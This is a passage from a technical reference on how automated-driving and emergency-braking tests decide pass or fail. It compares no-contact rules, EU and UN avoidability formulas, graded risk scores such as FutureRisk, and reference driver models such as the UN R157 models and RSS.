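The carmakers also objected to having to succeed in every run, and one of their proposals was to require success in only five runs out of seven. A vehicle that touches the dummy in one run out of twenty, on average, has a 70% chance of completing seven runs without contact, but a 99.6% chance of avoiding contact in at least five. The Alliance argued that weather and road temperature alone can change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres. NHTSA replied that the older brake standard allows repeated attempts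 because human test drivers need several to get the best out of the brakes, whereas under FMVSS 127 either the system brakes by itself or a robot presses the pedal. This answers only part of the objection, since a robot does not remove variation in the sensors or the asphalt. For that variation, NHTSA relies on its limits on test conditions and expects manufacturers to build in a margin.

The standard's future is uncertain. The Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. In 2024 it had defended the no-contact rule partly by pointing to rapid progress in tests at 70 km/h by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where the share of vehicles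 that avoided a stationary dummy in every run had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's administrator now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and early tests of 2025 models found that they still struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

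NHTSA announced no change to the no-contact criterion but asked for data on practicability and false braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary. Nearly all new vehicles now have automatic emergency brakes, so the dispute is about how well the brakes must work. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have completed a voluntary pledge to fit them to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes).

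### Collisions that nobody could avoid

NHTSA can require success in every run because it chose situations that it believes a well-designed vehicle can handle. A simulator runs through ranges of values, and some combinations make a crash unavoidable. In one of the 792 concrete cut-ins from the first section, the ego vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h cuts in 10 metres ahead. TTC is 0.4 seconds, and braking at 6 m/s² would take 52 metres to match the speeds. Every vehicle that relies on its brakes would crash, so we learn nothing about the system under test from a crash here. "No collisions ever" is therefore not enough as a rule, and someone has to decide which collisions count as failures.

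The EU rules for fully automated vehicles draw this line for cut-ins with a formula from simple mechanics. If the other car holds its speed, only the closing speed *v*<sub>rel</sub> matters.

1. The ego vehicle needs ρ = 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking. Meanwhile the gap shrinks by *v*<sub>rel</sub> × ρ.
2. The brakes need another τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. If the force builds up evenly, the effect is almost the same as no braking for half of that time and full braking for the other half. This uses up another *v*<sub>rel</sub> × τ/2.
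3. Full braking at β = 6 m/s² then takes *v*<sub>rel</sub>²/(2β), the same distance as in the DRAC formula.

The ego vehicle can avoid the collision if the gap is longer than the sum of these three distances. Dividing everything by *v*<sub>rel</sub> turns the gap into a TTC:

TTC at cut-in > *v*<sub>rel</sub>/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

The shortcut in step 2 makes the required gap about 2 centimetres too long, which hardly matters.

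At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the terms are 1.39, 0.10 and 0.15 seconds, so the limit is 1.64 seconds. If the vehicle carries standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation assumes gentler braking of 2.4 m/s² that builds up in 0.12 seconds. The terms are then 3.47, 0.10 and 0.06 seconds, and the limit is 3.63 seconds. Both limits match the values that the European Commission lists. At this speed, they correspond to distances of about 27 and 61 metres. An automated shuttle with standing passengers can therefore hit a car that cut in 60 metres ahead without breaking this rule, while an automated taxi with belted passengers would fail. The lower braking figure protects the people on board, who could fall in an emergency stop, but increases the risk to the people in the other car.

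TTC is measured when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane, and the rule applies only if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before then. A car moving sideways at half a metre per second takes 0.6 seconds to cover those 30 centimetres. In the cut-in used as an example throughout this reference, TTC would have dropped from 2.4 seconds to 1.8 by then. That is above the limit of 0.94 seconds for its closing speed of 30 km/h, so the late-braking run that ended in contact clearly fails. If the gaps in the 792 cut-ins are measured at the 30-centimetre point, a collision is excusable under the formula in 76 of them.

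UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, uses a limit of the same form, but with a fixed 0.35 seconds in place of the EU's 0.25. At a closing speed of 60 km/h the UN limit is 1.74 seconds, so the EU rule holds vehicles responsible for slightly more cut-ins. The UN rule applies only if the car that cuts in keeps its speed. The EU formula assumes this too, but the EU regulation does not make it a condition. Suppose a driver cuts in 30 metres ahead of a vehicle that is closing at 60 km/h, and then brakes as hard as possible. TTC at the cut-in is 1.8 seconds, so the EU formula counts the collision as avoidable, although the ego vehicle could not prevent it by braking.

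The EU limit applies in all weather. On a wet road where the ego vehicle can brake at only 5 m/s², a gap of 27 metres is too short to avoid a collision at a closing speed of 60 km/h, but it would be enough if the ego vehicle were travelling about 5 km/h slower. In effect, the ego vehicle has to slow down in the rain before another vehicle cuts in.

TTC here only determines which collisions count, so a vehicle that ends up a few centimetres from the other car still passes. But someone had to choose 6 m/s² and 0.1 seconds, which weakens the claim that a collision verdict needs no debatable numbers. A supporter can reply that these numbers describe braking, which engineers can measure on a track, whereas no measurement settles how close is too close. That is a good reply for the deceleration, but it is less convincing for the reaction time, which reflects what the regulator thinks a system ought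 to manage. The alternative is to ask whether a model of a careful human driver would have avoided the crash.

### Contact that somebody else caused

Under a plain collision criterion, an ego vehicle fails even if another car hits it from behind while it waits at a red light. Such rear-end collisions happen often in simulations built from recorded traffic, because the recorded cars cannot react. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind drives into it.

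The usual remedy is an at-fault rule, which counts only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. In nuPlan, a public simulation benchmark from the company Motional, the ego vehicle is at fault if it drives into something with its front, but not if another car hits it from behind or while it is standing still. A side collision counts only if the ego vehicle was straddling lanes or had left the drivable area. The European Commission has a similar rule for self-parking cars, which must avoid collisions only in their direction of driving.

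Rules based on the point of impact are easy to apply, but they can excuse bad driving. Suppose an ADS at 80 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag. A driver one second behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², will hit it. This is the crash that the carmakers warned NHTSA about, and an evaluator who never blames the car in front would pass the ADS. Such rules can also excuse an ADS for failing to brake. If it has a green light and sees another car about to run the red, it can drive on into a crash that it could easily have prevented, and the other driver gets the blame.

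In 2017, engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas that bases fault on distances instead. The formulas set a minimum gap for given speeds and a minimum response when the gap becomes too short. A vehicle that follows both is not to blame for a collision. This is more precise than looking at the point of impact, but the gap depends on assumed values for reaction time and braking rates, which have to be chosen much as they were for the EU's cut-in limit.

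A better reply is to ask whether different driving by the ego vehicle would have prevented the collision, regardless of who was to blame. The EU rules lend some support to this test, since they require an ADS to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, not only those it causes. Under this test, the ADS fails both for braking at the bag and for driving on into the red-light runner. Crash investigators can only estimate what would have happened otherwise, but a simulator can rerun the scenario with a different response. However, the result depends on how accurately the simulator models other drivers, and it may be worthless if the traffic is recorded and cannot react.

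### A vehicle that never moves

If collisions are the only criterion, a developer can improve the result by making the vehicle more timid. An automated taxi could avoid collisions at a junction by waiting until the road is empty in every direction, even if that takes ten minutes.

The problem barely arises with emergency brakes, because the test procedure sets the vehicle's approach speed. The equivalent fault is a system that brakes for everything, which would do very well in the no-contact tests. FMVSS 127 therefore includes two false-activation tests, in which the vehicle drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. The vehicle fails if the system brakes by 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more beyond what the driver commands. So even the simplest no-contact standard needs a numerical threshold, although only to catch unnecessary braking.

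An ADS chooses its own speed, so its evaluators need some measure of progress. In nuPlan, a run scores zero if the ego vehicle covers less than a fifth of the distance the human driver covered on the same route. The European rules mostly use words instead of numbers. An ADS must avoid disrupting the flow of traffic and must not slow down unnecessarily before it moves into a motorway exit lane. In the more concrete 2026 tests for self-parking cars, the tester puts an object in the car's path and then removes it. The car has to stop for the object and continue once the way is clear.

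Supporters of the collision verdict can fairly say that it was never meant to measure progress, and that a pass should require both no contact and a completed trip. But meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. A vehicle that must complete a left turn within 20 seconds has to accept smaller gaps in oncoming traffic than one allowed a minute. The time limit therefore helps determine how much risk the vehicle takes, and the collision verdict gives no basis for choosing that limit.

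A timid vehicle can also cause crashes it isn't part of. If it stops for no reason in a motorway lane, the next driver may swerve around it and hit a third car. This run would pass under a collision verdict, which counts only contact with the ego vehicle. Counting collisions between other simulated vehicles would catch the crash if the simulated drivers swerve and brake roughly as real ones do.

### A scrape and a fatal crash

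If a collision alone decides the result, a run in which the ego vehicle clips a bollard with its mirror fails just like one in which it kills a pedestrian. Every run without contact passes, however close the vehicle came to a collision.

One reply is that NHTSA's injury figures show that even slow contact hurts people. That is a good reason to fail both runs, but not to treat them as equally bad. Suppose a developer has to choose between two responses to a pedestrian who steps out. Hard braking always ends in contact, at no more than 8 km/h. Swerving avoids contact in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth the car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h. Swerving therefore causes a tenth as many collisions. At NHTSA's 1% risk of a serious injury or worse per impact, ten runs with braking would produce 0.1 such injuries on average. Swerving would produce more if a single impact at 50 km/h carries more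 than a 10% risk, which it does by a wide margin. A developer who tuned the system to minimize collisions would choose swerving, the more dangerous response.

The simplest remedy is to keep failing any test that ends in a collision, but also record the impact speed. In the cut-in example, an emergency brake that reduces the closing speed at impact from 30 to 20 km/h still fails, but engineers can see from the log that it removed more than half of the crash energy. The impact speed also helps them decide which failures to fix first. Using it to decide whether a test passes is harder, because someone then has to choose how much harm is acceptable. The EU rule for obstructed pedestrians avoids this choice only by requiring every car to slow by the same 20 km/h, however fast it is still going at impact.

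## The view that graded conflict measures should decide

Impact speed helps engineers rank only the runs that ended in a crash, and a well-developed system avoids contact in nearly all of its runs. In the cut-in example, one ego vehicle stays 10 metres behind the other car and another comes within 1.7 metres. Both pass a test that only checks for collisions. The first could have begun to brake up to 1.2 seconds later without crashing, but the second would have crashed with a delay of a quarter of a second.

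Supporters of graded measures agree that contact is a failure, but they think a run without contact can also fail, depending on how close it came to a crash.

### A risk score between 0 and 1

In *Using Time-to-React based on Naturalistic Traffic Object Behavior*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and BMW argue that dividing runs into accident and no accident loses relevant information. Their example, which concerns acceptance more than safety, is a near miss that is logged as accident-free although the passengers would reject the system after it. They also argue that a measure for testing must not rate a dangerous run as harmless, because a fault in the system would then go unnoticed. Worst time-to-collision meets this requirement, but its many false alarms would make a test reject vehicles that behaved properly. The group aims for a score that overstates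 the risk only slightly.

They calculate it from the recording after the run:

1. At each moment, they generate 100 possible short-term futures for every other vehicle by varying its acceleration and turn rate. Recordings of BMW drivers from a European field study show how likely each combination is. The ego vehicle keeps to its planned path.
2. For each future that ends in a collision, they calculate the time-to-react, which is the time left in which full braking, full steering or full acceleration could still prevent it.
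3. Each collision gets a weight. The weight is 1 if the time-to-react is half a second or less, because the system could no longer respond, and 0 from two seconds upwards. At one second it is about 0.49.
4. They multiply each weight by the probability of that future and add up the results.

If there is a 10% chance of a future that ends in a collision, and each such future leaves one second to react, the risk at that moment is 0.049. The risk of the whole run is the highest value reached during it. Wagner and colleagues describe this risk as a threat level, not the probability of a crash.

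They tried the score on three encounters. In a simulated rear-end crash, with the ego vehicle at 21 m/s and the other car at 10 m/s, the risk climbed steadily and reached 100% before contact, once the crash was unavoidable. In the second run, the ego vehicle overtook a car at twice its speed, which is common on motorways, and the risk peaked at around 0.01%. By worst time-to-collision, the overtaking was as dangerous as the rear-end run 1.5 seconds before impact. The third encounter was a real cut-in on a German motorway. The ego vehicle slowed from 26 to 24 m/s to restore its distance, and the risk never rose above about 0.4%.

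These results are sensible, but three encounters are too few to show how often the score is wrong. The claim that it avoids false negatives also depends on the 100 futures. These cover the range in which nearly all of the recorded drivers' inputs fell, so the score leaves out the risk that a driver falls asleep and swerves outside that range. Wagner and colleagues do not propose a limit for a pass. The 0.4% looks low because the reader already knows that the vehicle reacted well.

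### Searching for failures

The case for graded measures is stronger when they are used to choose which scenarios to run. The cut-in example has 792 concrete versions when only two speeds and the gap vary. Adding ten values each for the other car's braking and the road's grip makes 79,200. Engineers therefore often use an optimiser, a program that runs a few scenarios, compares their scores, and chooses the next ones in the direction of worse scores.

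An optimiser cannot work with a yes-or-no verdict, because every harmless scenario gets the same value, however close it comes to a crash. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) describes this problem for its own measure of criticality. Most scenarios and their neighbours have a value of zero, so the search can only pick at random. The paper adds an auxiliary score to guide the search. Once the search finds a critical scenario, a second procedure explores the ones around it.

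Many conflict measures cannot grade both misses and collisions. At a crossing, TTC and DRAC give every miss the same value, however narrow, while PET can rank misses but has no value for a collision.

*How unsafe was the scenario?* (2025), a paper from Eindhoven University of Technology, starts from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a component failure. The standard requires developers to look for unknown hazardous scenarios, and the paper treats this search as an optimisation problem in which each scenario is scored by how unsafe it was. The score has to reflect how close the ADS came to a collision in both time and space, but it can be calculated after the run, when the evaluator knows how every moment developed. The paper concludes that no existing measure meets the requirements for this score. Its own measure places a reference vehicle on the path that the ADS drove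 and considers the other paths that this vehicle could feasibly have taken from there. A narrow miss can then count as dangerous because a slightly different path would have ended in a crash, whereas TTC considers a single predicted path.

Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) use a much simpler score in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*. If the two vehicles don't collide, the score is minus the smallest distance between them in metres. If they do, it is half the collision speed in metres per second. The search maximizes this score.

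When the ego vehicle starts braking 1.5 seconds after the cut-in, a cut-in at 30 metres scores −11.7 and one at 20 metres scores −1.7. At 15 metres the cars collide at 6.3 m/s, which scores +3.1. The score rises as the gap shrinks, which directs the search towards smaller gaps, and it keeps rising as the crashes get worse. These figures use the distance between bumpers, whereas Javanmardi and colleagues treat the vehicles as points and note that real outlines could replace them.

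The score ignores speed unless there is contact, so stopping one metre short of a pedestrian counts the same as passing one metre away at 80 km/h. This wastes some runs in a search, but it would be a serious defect in a pass criterion.

A search that only tries to raise the score also tends to return many versions of the same crash. Javanmardi and colleagues therefore use an evolutionary algorithm that keeps separate groups of scenarios, sorted by the angles between the vehicles at the most critical moment. Sorting by starting values would count two cut-ins with different starting speeds as separate findings, even if both ended with the ego vehicle running into the other car's rear.

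A search for the worst scenarios may find some in which no vehicle could avoid a crash. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) find in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the tested vehicle can physically do, so they reject vehicles for crashes that were not their fault. A formula that determines which collisions are avoidable, like the EU's for cut-ins, can filter out these scenarios.

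Engineers usually assume that a vehicle that passes a difficult test will also pass the easier ones. Li and colleagues also tested eight openly available autopilots for this property and for a related one, that a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the autopilots lacked these properties. A search that finds the boundary between passing and crashing, and then treats everything on the easier side as safe, could therefore miss failures.

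Engineers can inspect the crashes that a search finds, so nobody has to agree that the search score is right. The need to search is therefore a strong reason to calculate graded measures, but not to let them decide whether a vehicle passes.

### A learned score and its evidence

A measure that decides has to rank runs correctly even when none of them ends in contact. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, designed a score called FutureRisk for this purpose. It runs from 0 to 1 and covers four seconds of recorded driving. For each other road user it works as follows:

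1. A formula gives the required safety time: reaction time, plus closing speed divided by the available braking, plus an allowance for uncertainty. The braking term is twice the one in the EU's cut-in formula, so it is more cautious.
2. A neural network adjusts this time to the situation. It can at most halve or double the typical value.
3. The network also estimates when a critical event will happen. This is a collision, or braking or swerving by either party that is harder than 95% of what the dataset contains for that type of encounter.
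4. The risk is roughly the probability that the critical event comes before the safety time is over. A final learned correction, also limited in size, adjusts the result.

The score then combines the risks from all road users as if they were independent. Five road users with a risk of 0.1 each give a total of 0.41. Because the total grows with the number of road users, Luo and colleagues compare only runs with the same surrounding traffic.

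The limits on the network are meant to keep the score interpretable, and according to the paper about 70% of the score still comes from physics. That figure is too high, because it counts everything before the final correction as physics, and steps 2 and 3 already contain learned estimates.

Luo and colleagues first tested whether the score agrees with collision labels in DeepAccident, a collection of simulated accidents. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run with a collision scores higher than a randomly chosen run without one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

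| Measure | AUROC for collisions | Rank correlation with hard braking or swerving, runs without collision |
|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.276 |
| TTC projected from present motion | 0.685 | 0.274 |
| PET | 0.667 | −0.093 |
| TTC read from the recorded paths | 0.646 | 0.006 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0.529 | 0.363 |

FutureRisk is clearly ahead in the first column, although part of its lead comes from the data. The version of TTC that uses the recorded paths checks whether two outlines later overlap, so it should find nearly every collision. It scored only 0.646 because it compares separate frames and can miss contacts that the dataset's labels include.

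The second column is closer to the purpose of a graded measure. It shows how well each measure ranks 6,630 runs without a collision by the hardest braking or swerving of either party. A value of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. Here FutureRisk is no better than ordinary TTC, and Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formulas, which came last on collisions, do best. However, FutureRisk led on a second dataset that it was not trained on, scoring 0.436 against 0.317 for the next best measure.

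Luo and colleagues acknowledge that graded risk has no unique ground truth, so they can only test against indirect references like this one. Hard braking is a questionable reference, because a vehicle that passes a pedestrian at arm's length without slowing down shows no evasive action and would count as very safe. The two columns also measure different things. When Luo and colleagues trained the network without the labels for critical events, its agreement with collisions rose slightly, to 0.821, but its correlation with evasive action fell to 0.082.

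Luo and colleagues then scored four planners, the programs that choose a vehicle's path, on up to 15 simulated clips each. The same two planners were safest by both mean risk and collision rate, but the two measures ranked the others, UniAD and VAD, in opposite orders. VAD had fewer collisions, while UniAD had the lower mean risk, 0.382 against 0.423. Luo and colleagues trace the disagreement almost entirely to one clip, in which UniAD hits another road user after 0.6 seconds and scores 0.962. VAD hits nothing within the four seconds, but it comes within 3.4 metres of another road user while closing at about 4 m/s, and scores 0.975. At that speed contact was less than a second away, so the high score is reasonable, and VAD may have passed the collision test only because the clip was too short.

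This explanation does not fit the averages. The two planners' scores for this clip differ by only 0.013, which adds less than 0.001 to the gap in mean risk over 15 clips. Leaving the clip out for both planners gives about 0.34 for UniAD and 0.38 for VAD, so UniAD still has the lower risk. The paper gets nearly equal values by leaving it out for VAD alone. The clip does affect the collision rate, where it counts against UniAD only, and with 15 clips a single collision changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. Fifteen clips are too few to decide which planner is safer by either measure.

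In another experiment, Luo and colleagues took one collision and shifted the ego vehicle's path sideways in small steps, up to six metres. A score based on TTC fell from 1 to 0 between two positions 2 centimetres apart, while FutureRisk never changed by more than 0.019 in a single step. That smoothness helps in comparing similar runs, but FutureRisk's changes over the six metres add up to only 0.19. In this example, its scores for a collision and for driving past with ample clearance therefore differ by at most 0.19, which leaves little room for a pass limit between them.

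### Margins written into rules

Regulators have had more success with simple margins than researchers have had with risk scores. The European Commission's junction rule, which the first section introduced for traffic at 50 km/h, sets a minimum TTC for traffic with priority. The limit comes from the distance that a driver with priority needs to stop:

1. The driver takes ρ = 1.5 seconds to react. At speed *v*, the car covers *v* × ρ in that time.
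2. Braking at β = 3 m/s² takes another *v*²/(2β).
3. Dividing both distances by *v* turns them into a time.

TTC of the priority traffic ≥ ρ + *v*/(2β)

| Speed of the priority traffic | Lowest permitted TTC | Distance at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.9 s | 24 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.8 s | 53 m |
| 70 km/h | 4.7 s | 92 m |
| 100 km/h | 6.1 s | 170 m |

The limit rises with speed, which corrects a weakness of a fixed TTC threshold. For crossing traffic, the regulation also defines TTC differently, as a vehicle's distance to the crossing point divided by its speed, whether or not the other vehicle will be there at the same time. In the earlier example of two cars at right angles, each travelling at 10 m/s, ordinary TTC jumped from 2.6 seconds to infinity when the second car started one metre further back. Under the EU definition, it rises from 2.6 to 2.7 seconds. The limit at that speed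 is 3.2 seconds, so if the second car has priority, the ego vehicle fails in both cases.

This margin is meant to let the other driver stop without braking hard, so it doesn't depend on whether near misses predict crashes. The limit still depends on chosen inputs. If the driver with priority were assumed to brake at 4 m/s² instead of 3, the limit at 50 km/h would fall from 3.8 to 3.2 seconds. Manufacturers may also use their own parameters instead of the European Commission's if they document them and support them with data from vehicles in service. The Commission's amendment of March 2026 replaced the diagram for this rule but did not change the numbers.

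The nuPlan benchmark (2023) combines time-to-collision (TTC) and collisions in one score. It runs each planner for up to 15 seconds per scenario, and in its closed-loop modes it calculates a score between 0 and 1. It starts with a weighted average in which progress and TTC each have a weight of 5, obeying the speed limit has 4 and comfort has 2. It then multiplies this average by several factors, one of which is zero after an at-fault collision with another road user. Hitting a static object halves the score.

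In this average, a run gets full credit for TTC if its minimum TTC stays above a fixed limit and no credit otherwise. So nuPlan reduces a continuous measure to a yes or no and puts the result into a continuous score, which a collision can still bring down to zero.

### The limit is a yes or no again

One objection is that any limit on a graded measure brings back a binary verdict. If the minimum TTC must stay above 1.5 seconds, a run at 1.49 fails and a run at 1.51 passes, although the two are practically identical. Everyone at least agrees that contact is different from no contact. Li and colleagues also stress that observing a violation is very different from inferring a risk from a surrogate measure.

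Supporters can answer that every pass/fail decision needs a line, and that it is better to draw it before anyone gets hurt. This is convincing where there is a reason for the line's position, as in the junction rule. It is much less convincing for the risk scores, for which neither Wagner and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues derive a pass limit. In the UniAD and VAD clip, no limit on FutureRisk could pass the contact-free run and fail the collision, because the collision has the lower score.

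A test can also make a binary verdict more informative without grading it. Like the supporters of graded measures, Li and colleagues worry that a pass may be luck. If a vehicle can drive through a green light without changing its speed, for example, the result does not show whether it was careful or reckless. They recommend tests in which a safe vehicle has to change its behaviour visibly, with a criterion that checks whether it does.

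### Low values in good driving

Good driving can also produce a low TTC. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary queue, brakes gently at 2 m/s² and stops two metres behind the last car. TTC reaches its minimum of 1.4 seconds when the ego vehicle has slowed to 10 km/h and is four metres from that car. A TTC limit of 1.5 seconds would fail this stop. The braking needed to avoid contact at that moment is only 1 m/s², so the stop would easily pass a DRAC limit.

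Other road users can also cause a low TTC. In the cut-in example, TTC is 2.4 seconds before the ego vehicle can react, so a limit of 2.5 seconds would fail every vehicle, including one that braked instantly. If the other car cut in at 10 metres instead of 20, TTC would start at 1.2 seconds, and a vehicle that braked hard at once and avoided the crash would still have a lower minimum TTC than one that reacted slowly in an easier scenario. Minimum TTC therefore reflects the difficulty of the scenario as well as the quality of the response. This does not matter when comparing two software versions in the same scenario, but it matters a great deal for a pass limit that has to hold across many scenarios.

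Wagner and colleagues' score handles part of this problem, since it accounts for whether the vehicle can still react. But the scenario still affects the score, because a late and aggressive cut-in leaves any vehicle with little time. To separate the scenario's effect from the vehicle's performance, an evaluator has to know what a good response to that cut-in would have achieved.

### Driving for the score

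Tuning a system to a safety margin may make it overly cautious. Under nuPlan's weights, a planner that covers the same distance as the human driver, obeys the speed limit and drives comfortably, but dips below the TTC limit once, scores 0.69. Other things being equal, a planner that never dips below the TTC limit but covers only a quarter of the distance scores 0.77. nuPlan gives zero to any run that covers less than a fifth of the human driver's distance, which rules out the worst cases, but above that point the slow planner still scores higher.

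The junction rule has a similar cost, which grows with traffic. Suppose an automated taxi needs four seconds to turn across a lane where cars travel at 50 km/h. It has to finish while the next car is still 3.8 seconds away, so it needs a gap of 7.8 seconds. A driver who is content to clear the lane one second ahead of the next car needs only five. If cars arrive at random, the average waits are as follows:

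| Traffic in the lane | Wait for a 7.8 s gap | Wait for a 5 s gap |
|---|---|---|
| 600 cars an hour | 8 s | 3 s |
| 1,500 cars an hour | 52 s | 12 s |

Waiting 52 seconds may be reasonable to avoid forcing others to brake, but it also delays the drivers queuing behind the taxi, and some of them may overtake it in a dangerous place. Judging by collisions also favours waiting, but requiring a margin favours it more strongly, because it rules out many manoeuvres that would have ended without contact.

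Tuning a planner to a learned score can distort driving in less obvious ways. FutureRisk counts hard braking by the ego vehicle as a critical event, so a planner trained to lower its FutureRisk score could learn to brake more gently even when hard braking is the right response. Luo and colleagues use the score only to evaluate finished runs and did not test training a planner on it.

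## The view that a reference driver should set the standard

Evaluators can find out what a good response would have achieved by running a reference driver, which is a model of a human driver, through the same scenario as the system under test. The model's result sets the standard. Suppose that in the cut-in example the model ends up 10 metres behind the other car. An ego vehicle that came within 1.7 metres did much worse than a good driver would have, and a crash would be inexcusable. If the model crashes too, it would be unfair to fail the system for crashing.

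Comparing an automated vehicle with a reference driver resembles the way people assign blame on the road. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the principle that an automated vehicle is to blame if it causes an accident that a careful and competent driver would have avoided in the same scenario. Comparing crash rates instead would require a baseline rate for each set of operating conditions.

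This standard depends on how the reference driver is modelled. Wang and colleagues take "careful" to mean recognising a risk in time, and "competent" to mean handling the car well in response. A reference driver that notices danger late will let risky systems pass, while one that is too careful will push systems towards slow, hesitant driving. Wang and colleagues recommend basing the model on how skilled drivers act in emergencies, because routine driving rarely shows what a driver can do.

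### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to manage risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex offers two driver models as guidance for three motorway scenarios: another vehicle cuts in, the car ahead brakes suddenly, or the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle.

Evaluators simulate the reference driver model in a concrete scenario. If the model avoids a collision, the scenario counts as preventable, and the automated system must avoid a collision too. Scenarios in which the model crashes count as unpreventable. UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some of these collisions as well, but does not require it.

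Wang and colleagues call the first of the two the Japanese driver model. Its parameters come from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. In a cut-in it works as follows:

1. The model ignores the other car until the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before it can brake.
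4. It brakes only if TTC is below 2 seconds.
5. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

Suppose that in the cut-in example the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars are 1.9 metres wide, and the other car moves sideways at half a metre per second. Its centre passes the 0.375-metre limit 0.85 seconds before its side touches the lane line. The model is ready to brake 0.3 seconds after the touch, brakes 0.1 seconds later, when TTC falls to 2 seconds, and ends up 9.7 metres behind the other car. The scenario is therefore preventable, so a system that crashes in it fails. A system that comes within 1.7 metres passes, despite coming much closer than the model did, because the regulation uses the model only to decide which collisions count.

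In repeated simulations with smaller gaps at these speeds, the model avoids contact if the gap is at least 9.5 metres when the other car touches the line. If that car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s instead, the model needs 14.2 metres, because its reaction time is the same but the car arrives sooner. The minimum gap under the regulation's TTC limit for cut-ins falls from 13.7 metres to 10.4, because a car moving sideways faster sooner reaches the point 30 centimetres into the lane where the limit applies. When a car cuts in 12 metres ahead, a collision is therefore excusable under the model only if the cut-in was fast, and under the TTC limit only if it was slow.

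At closing speeds above roughly 100 km/h, full braking that starts at a TTC of 2 seconds is too late to prevent a collision. Under the 2-second condition, the model therefore hits a slow car no matter how early that car moved over, and the regulation's method counts the collision as unpreventable.

### A driver who brakes early and gently

The regulation's other model is the Fuzzy Safety Model. It is named for fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly dangerous instead of only safe or unsafe, and it brakes harder when the danger is greater.

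The model first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, will reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has completely passed it. If so, it calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The critical score assumes that the other car holds its speed. It is 0 if comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would avoid contact after the reaction time, and 1 if even 6 m/s² would not. The proactive score assumes that the other car might brake to a standstill at 7 m/s². It depends on two distances, where *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, *u* is the other car's speed and the reaction time τ is 0.75 seconds:

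safe distance = *v*τ + *v*²/(2 × 4) − *u*²/(2 × 7) + 2 metres

unsafe distance = *v*τ + *v*²/(2 × 6) − *u*²/(2 × 7)

The regulation subtracts another 2 metres from the actual gap before comparing it with these distances. In the cut-in example, the proactive score therefore rises from 0 at a gap of 69 metres to 1 at 46 metres. If the critical score is 0, the model brakes at 4 m/s² times the proactive score. Otherwise it brakes at 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the critical score.

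The other car is 33 metres ahead when it starts to move sideways. The proactive score is 1 and the critical score is 0, so the model brakes at 4 m/s². It starts braking 0.85 seconds before the other car touches the line and ends up about 17 metres behind it. But the model has no equivalent of the 0.375-metre limit, so it can also brake for a car that drifts a little and then corrects.

### Minimum duties instead of a driver

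Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does not imitate a human driver. It sets out the least that a responsible one has to do. For a car following another, the minimum distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *u*²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

or zero if the result is negative. The formula describes a bad case. The car ahead, at speed *u*, brakes as hard as it can, at *b*<sub>max</sub>. The following car, at speed *v*, accelerates at *a* during its response time ρ and then brakes at only *b*<sub>min</sub>. If the gap is at least *d*, the cars do not touch.

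With *a* set to zero and the Fuzzy Safety Model's values for the other parameters, the distance in the cut-in example is 65 metres. This is the Fuzzy Safety Model's safe distance without its 2-metre margin. If both cars travel at 80 km/h, the distance is 43 metres, or 1.9 seconds, slightly more than the 1.8 seconds that Germany recommends. The distance depends heavily on the values used. If a developer promises braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the cut-in distance falls from 65 metres to 44.

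Under RSS, the driver of the other car is responsible for the short gap because that car cuts in at 20 metres. The ego vehicle still has to respond within ρ by braking at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder. A system that does only this ends up 5 metres behind the other car. The system that started braking after 1.5 seconds responded too late, so it fails although it avoided contact.

| Standard | Starts braking, relative to the other car touching the line | Strongest braking | Closest gap |
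|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | 0.4 s after | 7.6 m/s² | 9.7 m |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.85 s before | 4 m/s² | 17 m |
| RSS, minimum response | 0.75 s after | 4 m/s² | 5.1 m |

All three avoid the collision in this mild cut-in, but a criterion that compared margins would produce very different results depending on which standard the evaluator chose.

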